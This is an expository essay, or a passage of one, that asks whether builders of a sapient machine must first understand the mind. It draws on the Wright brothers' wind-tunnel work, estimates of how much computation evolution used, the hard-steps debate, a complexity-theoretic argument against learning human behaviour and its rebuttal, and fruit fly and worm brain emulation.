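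where *S* is the area of the wing, *V* is its speed through the air, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant. The usual value of *k* was 0.005, for lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected, they worked out from their own measurements that *k* was closer to 0.0033. The old value had exaggerated lift by half. Much of the remaining error came from *C*, because the published figures were for a wing of a different shape.

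In autumn 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and measured the lift of dozens of small metal wings. Their next glider performed much as they had calculated, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine. They could predict how much lift a wing would give, but they couldn't fully explain why. Mathematicians worked out the basic theory of lift in the same decade, and Ludwig Prandtl extended it to wings of realistic length in about 1918.

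The Wrights did more than tinker. They treated lift, power and control as separate problems, and when they found no useful data on propellers, they devised their own theory of the propeller as a wing that moves in a circle. Quick feedback mattered too. They made hundreds of glides in 1902, whereas their rival Samuel Langley launched his full-sized aeroplane with a pilot only twice, in late 1903, and it crashed both times.

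### Which kind of knowledge a builder needs

None of these makers needed to know why a thing first arose. The Wrights watched birds to see how they steered, but why flight had evolved made no difference to their work, and biologists still disagree about whether the ancestors of birds first took off from trees or from the ground. Someone can likewise build a sapient machine without knowing whether group life or foraging enlarged the human brain.

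Partial knowledge of how a thing works was useful in every case, and it mattered more when the makers had less to copy. Hadza bow makers can rely on an inherited design, but Watt would hardly have thought of a separate chamber without knowing where the steam went. A complete theory came later or not at all, but the makers needed a way to tell a better version from a worse one.

Trial and error has also failed. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn other metals into gold, and they had no theory from which they could have learned that no chemical reaction can do this. The nuclear reactor is a more troubling example because it was possible to build, but people would probably never have built one by tinkering. A pile of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction looks much like a heap of rock. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team could tell that their reactor was getting closer with each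 layer they added because they were counting neutrons, which they knew to do only because they had a theory.

Turing used the same comparison for minds. He wrote that in most minds an idea produces less than one new idea on average, so the process dies away as it does in a pile below the critical size, but in a few minds one idea sets off a whole theory. If sapience has a threshold like this, and nothing measurable changes until a machine crosses it, builders do need a theory to know what to measure. Deutsch holds a similar position, since he regards creating explanations as different in kind from everything else programs do.

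Builders are probably in a better position than that. Other animals and young children have partial versions of most of the abilities that make up sapience, and researchers can already measure these without agreeing on what produces them. The ability to create new explanations is the hardest to measure this way, but it also has lesser forms that a builder could test for, such as figuring out why an unfamiliar device has stopped working.

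## What evolution shows about finding minds by search

Natural selection produced sapience without any understanding of it. Genes changed at random, animals with some variants left more offspring than others, and after hundreds of millions of years one species could talk and do mathematics. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that if a blind process could find a sapient mind, people with computers probably can too.

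### The evolutionary argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version of this argument in 2010. He argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, comparing intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before people managed it.

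The argument refutes the strictest form of the understanding requirement, because at least one process produced sapience without anyone understanding its cause. A person can also set up a similar process deliberately, which answers the objection that the requirement applies only to deliberate builders and that natural selection had no goal. For decades, computer scientists have used evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies of a program, test them, keep the best and repeat. Someone who found a sapient program this way would need to understand the tests but not the program.

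This does not show that anyone could carry out the search. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that concluding from evolution's success that people could soon do the same also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and that engineers will either have enough computing power to repeat the search or be clever enough to shorten it. They add that someone who is very confident in engineers' cleverness hardly needs the evolutionary argument, since such engineers could also solve problems that evolution could not.

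### How much computation evolution used

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of evolution's search in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. ("TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Cotra's "evolution anchor" is the amount of computation that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed. It is measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication:

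total operations = time × number of animals × operations per second in each animal

Nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, or about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were tiny, so Cotra used nematode worms as the typical animal. About 10<sup>21</sup> of these worms are alive at any moment, and Cotra assumed that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 operations a second. Together, the worms would do 10<sup>41</sup> operations in 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

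Shulman and Bostrom had started from insects instead. They multiplied 10<sup>19</sup> insects by the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at once. The total computation needed to simulate these neurons over a billion years depends enormously on how detailed the simulation of each one must be.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations for a billion years of evolution |
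|---|---|---|
| Abstract model that treats neurons in groups | 1–10 | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Realistic behaviour in each part of the cell | 10<sup>9</sup>–10<sup>10</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give their result as the speed a computer would need to finish in one year, which ranges from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The top of that range matches the last row of the table. The bottom seems about a thousand times too low for their inputs, which give a total close to Cotra's when combined with the neuron model that needs the least computation.

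AI developers rarely publish how much computation they use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the largest known total at the time. If the largest runs of 2026 used 20 times as much, Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup> would still be ten trillion times larger. A good AI chip performs very roughly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so 10<sup>41</sup> operations would take 10<sup>29</sup> joules, more than the world would use in 100 million years at its current rate.

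Engineers are not going to repeat evolution neuron by neuron, and Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in the overall forecast, which also used several much lower estimates. One of these covers only the computation a single brain performs while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for about 30 years, this comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which large training runs already exceed. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed to learn. The computation needed to find a sapient machine by search therefore depends mostly on how much of that design work engineers would have to repeat.

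### Why engineers might need less

Evolution was an inefficient search for intelligence because it selected for reproductive success. A more intelligent animal may leave fewer offspring than a less intelligent one if it needs more food or takes longer to mature. Where most animals die early, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection also acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. An engineer can select directly for performance on reasoning tests and make each test only slightly harder than the last.

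Shulman and Bostrom list other ways to save computation. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get energy. A programmer can rule out changes that never work, while evolution keeps repeating fatal mutations. A test of reasoning can also be shorter than an animal's life. They think that such savings could remove many zeros from the total, but they can't say whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. Removing 13 would bring Cotra's figure down to 10<sup>28</sup>, so whether the search is feasible depends on how many zeros the savings remove.

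Modern training also gets far more information out of each test. An animal's death shows that something about it was unsuited to its surroundings, but not which gene was at fault. When a neural network makes an error, the computer can work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each parameter would have affected that error. This typically takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. For a network with a billion parameters, getting the same information by altering one parameter at a time would take about a billion runs.

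This advantage is limited to improving the parameters of a network whose general design somebody has already chosen, and the calculation requires an error that changes smoothly with the parameters. Evolution could alter the design as well. Engineers mostly look for better designs by reasoning and experiment, and nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find a design as good as the one children inherit.

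### Why engineers might need more

Cotra's figure counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not what it would take to simulate the weather, predators, fruit and everything else in the real world where they evolved. If intelligence evolves only in a realistic world, simulating that world could take much more computation than simulating the brains. Simulating every atom would be infeasible. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

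They doubt that so much realism is necessary, because an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of our ancestors' environment. That seems right for tasks such as proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer without simulating anything physical. It is less clear for skills such as judging what a stranger wants, because a realistic test would have to include a stranger who behaves like a real person.

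Cotra's estimate could also be too low because it covers only one planet, on which the search succeeded. If the search fails on almost every planet with life, anyone who ran it once should expect to fail too, and the estimate should include the computation for all the failed runs.

### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

People can't easily tell whether Earth was lucky, because they could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces such intelligence. In either case, every species that asks the question will find that evolution produced its intelligence. This is an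 observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for an observer to exist also limit what the observer can see.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everybody knows these rules, and a woman discovers that she is in room 7.

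Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that she should favour possibilities in which more people exist. Since 100 times as many people exist after tails, this cancels the advantage of heads, and she should think the two equally likely.

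The rules give very different answers about evolution. Under the self-sampling assumption, if the woman compares herself only with other evolved, intelligent beings, she learns nothing about how easily intelligence evolves, because all of them come from planets where it did. If she adds the self-indication assumption, she should think easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as she otherwise would, because it produces so many more observers. No evidence from biology could outweigh a factor that large. But the same rule would make her certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like her, provided she gave the idea any chance to begin with. Many people find this hard to accept, so the evolutionary argument is stronger if it can also draw on the history of life.

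### Crows, octopuses and apes

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so clever animals from other lineages are useful evidence. The last ancestor that people share with octopuses was a small, wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. The last one they share with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and the last one they share with elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom note that tool use and complex learning evolved separately in these lines, from very simple beginnings in the case of the octopus. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a brain like a crow's can't have required a one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> accident each time.

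Apes share most of their ancestry with humans, so their intelligence was largely inherited from the same ancestors rather than evolved independently. It does show how much was already in place before the human line separated. Capuchin monkeys are a better test of whether large brains evolve repeatedly, because they evolved large brains for their body size in South America, separately from apes in Africa and Asia.

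None of these cases rules out luck in what the animals inherited from their shared ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and often the same controlling genes. The shared ancestor already had both. Some equally obscure feature of that ancestor might have made large brains possible later. Nervous systems may have evolved only once. If evolving the neuron took luck, an engineer might depend on that luck too, although artificial networks do a great deal with extremely simplified neurons.

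A clever animal's way of solving problems might also be hard to extend to new kinds of problems. Chess programs beat every human player, but their methods don't extend to medicine or conversation. A similar limit is plausible for the octopus, because most of its neurons are in its arms. It is less likely for crows, whose densely packed forebrains support a wider range of skills.

The most serious gap is between crows or apes and people, since nothing outside the human family has crossed it. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it appears, because the first species to develop advanced technology takes over much of the planet, as humans have done, and leaves others little chance to follow. So a sapient species would usually be the only one on its planet even if the gap were easy to cross.

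### The dispute over hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that most of Earth's habitable period had passed before intelligence evolved. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the time a star stays suitable for life, so he thought it much more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, intelligent species would usually appear early in a planet's life, and humans did not. Carter concluded that it is far longer, so most planets like Earth never produce an intelligent species.

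Later writers call the obstacles "hard steps", changes so improbable that each would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life, complex cells and human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson explains the idea with a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. In the rare attempts that succeed, a lock that would normally take ten hours and one that would take a million years open after about the same time, because the burglar must have been lucky with both to finish within the hour. The time a hard lock took in a successful attempt therefore shows little about how hard it was.

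It does show something about how many there were. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Suppose that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and that people appeared with 1.1 billion years to spare. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share on which it evolves at least this early is

(4.4 / 5.5)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

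The share is 51% with three hard steps, 21% with seven, about 1% with 20, and roughly one in five billion with 100. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few hard steps but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the roughly six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, a very short part of Earth's history.

This is only moderately reassuring for someone trying to build a mind. A single step could still be almost impossibly hard, and if it was the last one, we could learn nothing about it from apes and crows. But most of the usual candidates for such a step came long before brains. The origin of life and the first complex cells may have needed enormous luck, and an engineer with a computer can skip both.

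In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues argued in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, new forms of life appeared fairly soon after the environment allowed them. Complex animals, for example, need oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air contained too little. If they are right, humans could not have arrived much earlier, and Carter's reasoning fails, because the pace of evolution depended on changes to the planet's surface rather than on a series of lucky accidents.

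Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Similar changes may have occurred in lineages that died out and left no trace. Or the first organisms to make a change may have occupied the available space and prevented others from repeating it, much as humans may now be doing.

Their account explains the long delay before animals better than the shorter one before sapience. There was enough oxygen to support large, active animals for hundreds of millions of years before anything on Earth made a stone tool. Whales, elephants and monkeys evolved their large brains only within about the last 40 million years, which suggests that brains also needed a long time to develop once the environment was suitable. Still, if much of the wait was for oxygen, the age of life on Earth makes finding a design for a mind look much harder than it is.

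### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some cognitive scientists think the search is hopeless for a mathematical reason. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle. But they argue that no practical method can produce such a machine by learning from examples of human behaviour.

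Their argument concerns how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its cube. For a problem of size 300, the cube is 27 million. If the number of steps instead doubles each time the size rises by one, the same problem takes about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

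Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves roughly as people do. They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they make it easy for her in several ways:

- Her examples contain no errors or irrelevant details.
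- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented.
- A suitable program exists and runs quickly.
- She needs only a small chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

For a situation *s* described by *n* binary digits, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* the set that would be human-like. The program has to choose a human-like behaviour with a probability of at least

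|*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations become more complicated. If one of two possible behaviours is right, guessing succeeds half the time, so with *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the program would have to be right just 50.01% of the time.

The proof connects this task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a source of examples, each a string of digits labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must decide which is true. Hirahara had shown in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning short programs of this kind is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods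 for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings of digits as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on examples from the source.
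3. Test the resulting program on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If it beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Every step is fast, so she would have a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. If no such way exists, her learning method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems made in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but behave quite differently from people in a huge number of situations.

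### Human data and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that the proof would work for learning from arbitrary data. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method learns everything. But he says the proof does not work for learning human behaviour, which is what van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved intractable. He points out that *D* changes its meaning partway through. When they introduce the task, *D* is a source of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample quickly, including ones that have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

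Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if sound, would also rule out things machines already do. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data describing human behaviour, so the same reasoning applied to labelled photographs would imply that no machine can learn to recognise objects in them, which machines have done well since 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which requires only averaging the brightness of their pixels.

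Real data has structure that a learner can use. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and nearby points in a photograph usually have similar colours. Engineers give a learning method an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, such as the convolution in vision networks. Nobody knows whether an equally helpful bias exists for the whole of human behaviour, but the proof does not rule one out.

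Children are another example, since each child learns to behave like a human from limited experience, using a brain that evolved for the task. That brain would presumably fail on most of the artificial sources in the proof, but this would not matter for learning human behavior. Language models likewise predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, whereas the theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance.

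Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a minimum for the real difficulty because they gave Dr Ingenia such favourable conditions, but nobody has shown that her problem is easier than the real one overall. Although perfect data helps her, she has to cope with whatever source it comes from, which makes her task harder.

The proof's supporters might repair it by finding a human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For instance, people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, some of which scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy answers that a record of the intermediate steps would make such a procedure much easier to learn, and that programs already exist for most of the complicated procedures people follow. If the record leaves out a secret key, no learner can predict the scrambled message, but neither could another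 person, so failing to predict it would hardly make a machine less human-like.

Van Rooij has suggested that the proof's restriction to sources a computer can sample quickly is important. Guerzhoy replies that this still admits many sources unlike anything people do. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion, and their 2026 paper *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* again relies on the idea that AI systems are decoys. Guerzhoy's objection, published in 2026 in the same journal as the original proof, seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It does not show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

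Evolution poses a separate problem for anyone who believes that making a human-like mind is intractable by any method. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Earth, a physical system, made such minds. Either the task was tractable, perhaps because the usual belief about NP-hard problems is wrong, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here and we notice it only because of the selection effect.

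This dilemma can be resolved because intractability describes how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so a planet that performs 10<sup>41</sup> operations can solve a single case of a problem that would be infeasible at larger sizes. Evolution also never had to imitate human behaviour from examples, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem. But someone building a machine mind also needs to solve only one case, and can start with far more information than evolution had.

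## Copying a brain without knowing why it evolved

Engineers could try to copy an existing human brain instead of having to find a design for a sapient one, as evolution did. Whole brain emulation would mean measuring a particular brain in enough detail to build a computer model of its cells and connections that behaves as the brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a plan for this in 2008. Engineers would need to know how neurons and synapses work to carry it out, but not why human ancestors evolved so many of them.

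*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, whereas an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal processes at some chosen level of detail. In one of the report's examples, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

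### From a living brain to a working model

The work has six main steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into slices a few tens of millionths of a millimetre thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses.
3. Trace every neuron from slice to slice. AI does most of this, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Assign properties to the cells and synapses, such as whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, and how strongly.
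5. Run the resulting model on a computer.
6. Compare its activity and behaviour with those of the living animal.

Tracing produces a wiring diagram, or connectome, and requires skill and patience but very little theory of how brains think. Knowledge of mechanism matters most in the fourth step, because electron microscope images show where the synapses are but little about the molecules that determine their effects. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, and it lets researchers label particular proteins at the same time.

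Slicing destroys the brain, so anyone who wants to know how its neurons behaved must record them beforehand. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every signal.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 a consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of about 127,400 of the neurons, based on a slightly earlier version of the diagram.

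Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level. When one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to by an amount proportional to

*s* × *w* × *n*

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *w* is the strength of a single synapse. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires in turn. The wiring diagram supplies *n*, and a prediction of which chemical the neuron releases supplies *s*. The researchers adjusted only *w*, which has the same value for all 50 million synapses. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons strongly activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts.

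They then stimulated 106 other types of neuron in the feeding region, both in the model and in living flies genetically altered so that light would switch on the chosen cells. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made flies extend their mouthparts. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, although predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. The 10 successes out of 11 are more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. The model also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae, although nobody had tuned it to do so.

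These results depended on the real wiring. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the strengths were correct.

The failures show what the model lacks. One type of neuron, Phantom, makes real flies extend their mouthparts, probably by silencing a second neuron that normally holds the response back. But every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. The model's synapses also don't change with experience, so it can't learn.

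### Simulated flies with bodies

The 2024 diagram covered only the brain, but most of the neurons that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, September 2026) describes a map of both. The map contains 166,700 neurons, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, and is the largest complete wiring diagram of any animal's brain so far.

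Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus have connected the wiring of a fruit fly's nerve cord to a detailed model of its body. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that they linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn while walking, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that of living flies. Activating those neurons directly also made it turn.

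In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits it with 91% accuracy in behaviour. That number probably comes from the earlier model without a body, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of that model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were right. Eon's fly can't form memories.

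Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a copy is accurate. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated this by connecting the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly. The body's sensors fed signals into the worm's wiring, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The creature walked much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. The trained network had evidently learned to make up for whatever the wiring got wrong. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically using a trained network and no biological wiring.

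Many of the fly demonstrations that spread online after the male map's release have the same problem. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of those with available code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly appears to play a virtual-reality rhythm game, but its maker said that it had trained too heavily on a single song and could not play others.

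Training can still help if researchers check what happens inside the model. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. They did not fit it to recordings of neurons, but its cells came to respond to particular directions of movement much as the corresponding cells do in living flies. The digital sphinx could not have passed this comparison with living cells.

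### The worm after forty years

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986 after about 15 years of work. No one has copied the worm's nervous system in the decades since, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to do so.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl. The virtual worm's neurons drive its muscles, but its body sends no information back. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds that feedback and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, but it includes only 136 of a real worm's neurons. A living worm also sleeps, changes its search pattern when food runs out, and learns which smells to avoid.

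The worm is hard to simulate partly because researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its cells, so the OpenWorm team had to borrow many values from other species. Signals also travel between neurons that aren't wired together. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while they watched the others, measuring the effect of one neuron on another for 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release neuropeptides that can reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them.

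The wiring also varies, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Both still behave like worms, so a copy might not need every connection to be right to have the general abilities of its species. But a copy meant to preserve one individual's memories would have less room for error.

Another approach is to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without modelling its cells. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

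Copying a worm may still be possible. Worm researchers have had tools for activating chosen neurons with light only since 2005, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But the work on worms shows that most of the fourth step can remain even after the wiring diagram is complete.

### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, give or take perhaps 10 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The table uses estimates from Zanichelli and colleagues for images with a resolution of 10 nanometres.

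| Animal | Neurons | Images of the whole brain (terabytes) | Share of the brain mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 4–12 (whole body) | All |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | About 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion | Less than 0.0001% |

The mouse figure refers to a cubic millimetre of visual cortex that a consortium published in 2025. It holds fewer neurons than a fly's brain, about 120,000, but it has 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as a fly's brain does. People have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of these neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

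Tracing and checking each neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm wiring diagram, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sets budgets of $1 billion for a mouse brain, or about $14 per neuron, and $100 billion for a human brain, or about $1.16 per neuron. It projects that the cost per neuron could fall to around $1 by 2030.

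Almost all of the uncertainty about the cost of mapping a mouse brain is about human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, but proofreading the map would cost $7–21 billion. Newer AI tracing makes far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a few cubic millimetres. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be nearer half a billion dollars. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* recommends a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

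Storing the finished human diagram would be much easier than storing the images. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, assumes that each neuron takes part in 10,000 synapses and halves the total, since every synapse joins two neurons:

0.5 × 86 billion × 10,000 = 4.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses

A bare list of which neuron connects to which takes 14 bytes per synapse. Five bytes identify each of the two neurons, and two more identify the point of contact on each. The list would fill about 6 petabytes. Recording the position and size of each contact raises this to 46 bytes per synapse and about 20 petabytes. Other plausible counts of neurons and synapses give totals from 0.14 to 95 petabytes.

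These totals leave out the strength of each synapse. Storing each strength as a four-byte number would add only 1.7 petabytes, but nobody can measure the strengths of hundreds of trillions of synapses.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, a human brain would require 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory and roughly 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, a rate the largest supercomputers can already reach. Moving that much data between chips quickly enough would be harder.

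The most serious gap is in recordings. Researchers can record a large share of a worm's or young fish's neurons, but in people they can record only tiny areas, during medical treatment. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies and fish would hold for human neurons, or how much molecular detail they would need. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is probably a few decades away.

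### What a working copy would settle

Suppose a copied human brain could hold a conversation, learn a new trade and solve unfamiliar problems. Its makers would not have needed to know why the human brain grew larger as it evolved, or even what distinguishes it from a chimpanzee's, since the same procedure would copy a chimpanzee's brain too. A working copy would therefore refute the understanding requirement, if that requirement means builders must know either of these things.

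The makers would still have to know how each kind of cell affects its neighbours and how synapses change with experience, because a copy whose synapses never changed could not learn the trade. This is nearly the reverse of what Byrnes thinks builders need, since someone copying a brain has to understand the biology but not the larger learning process.

Someone who believes understanding must come first could cite the worm to argue that copyists cannot tell which details to include until they know what the details do. This is a reasonable objection to relying on scanning alone. But researchers can also add a detail, such as neuropeptides, to a model and see whether it then behaves more like the animal. They can run many such trials with a worm but very few with a human brain, so the objection is stronger if results from small animals turn out to apply poorly to people.

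The makers might also fill the gaps by training, as the designers of the digital sphinx did. This could produce a machine that had human-like general intelligence but was a poor copy of anybody's brain. It would count against the understanding requirement as much as an accurate copy would, but it would be little use for learning how people think.

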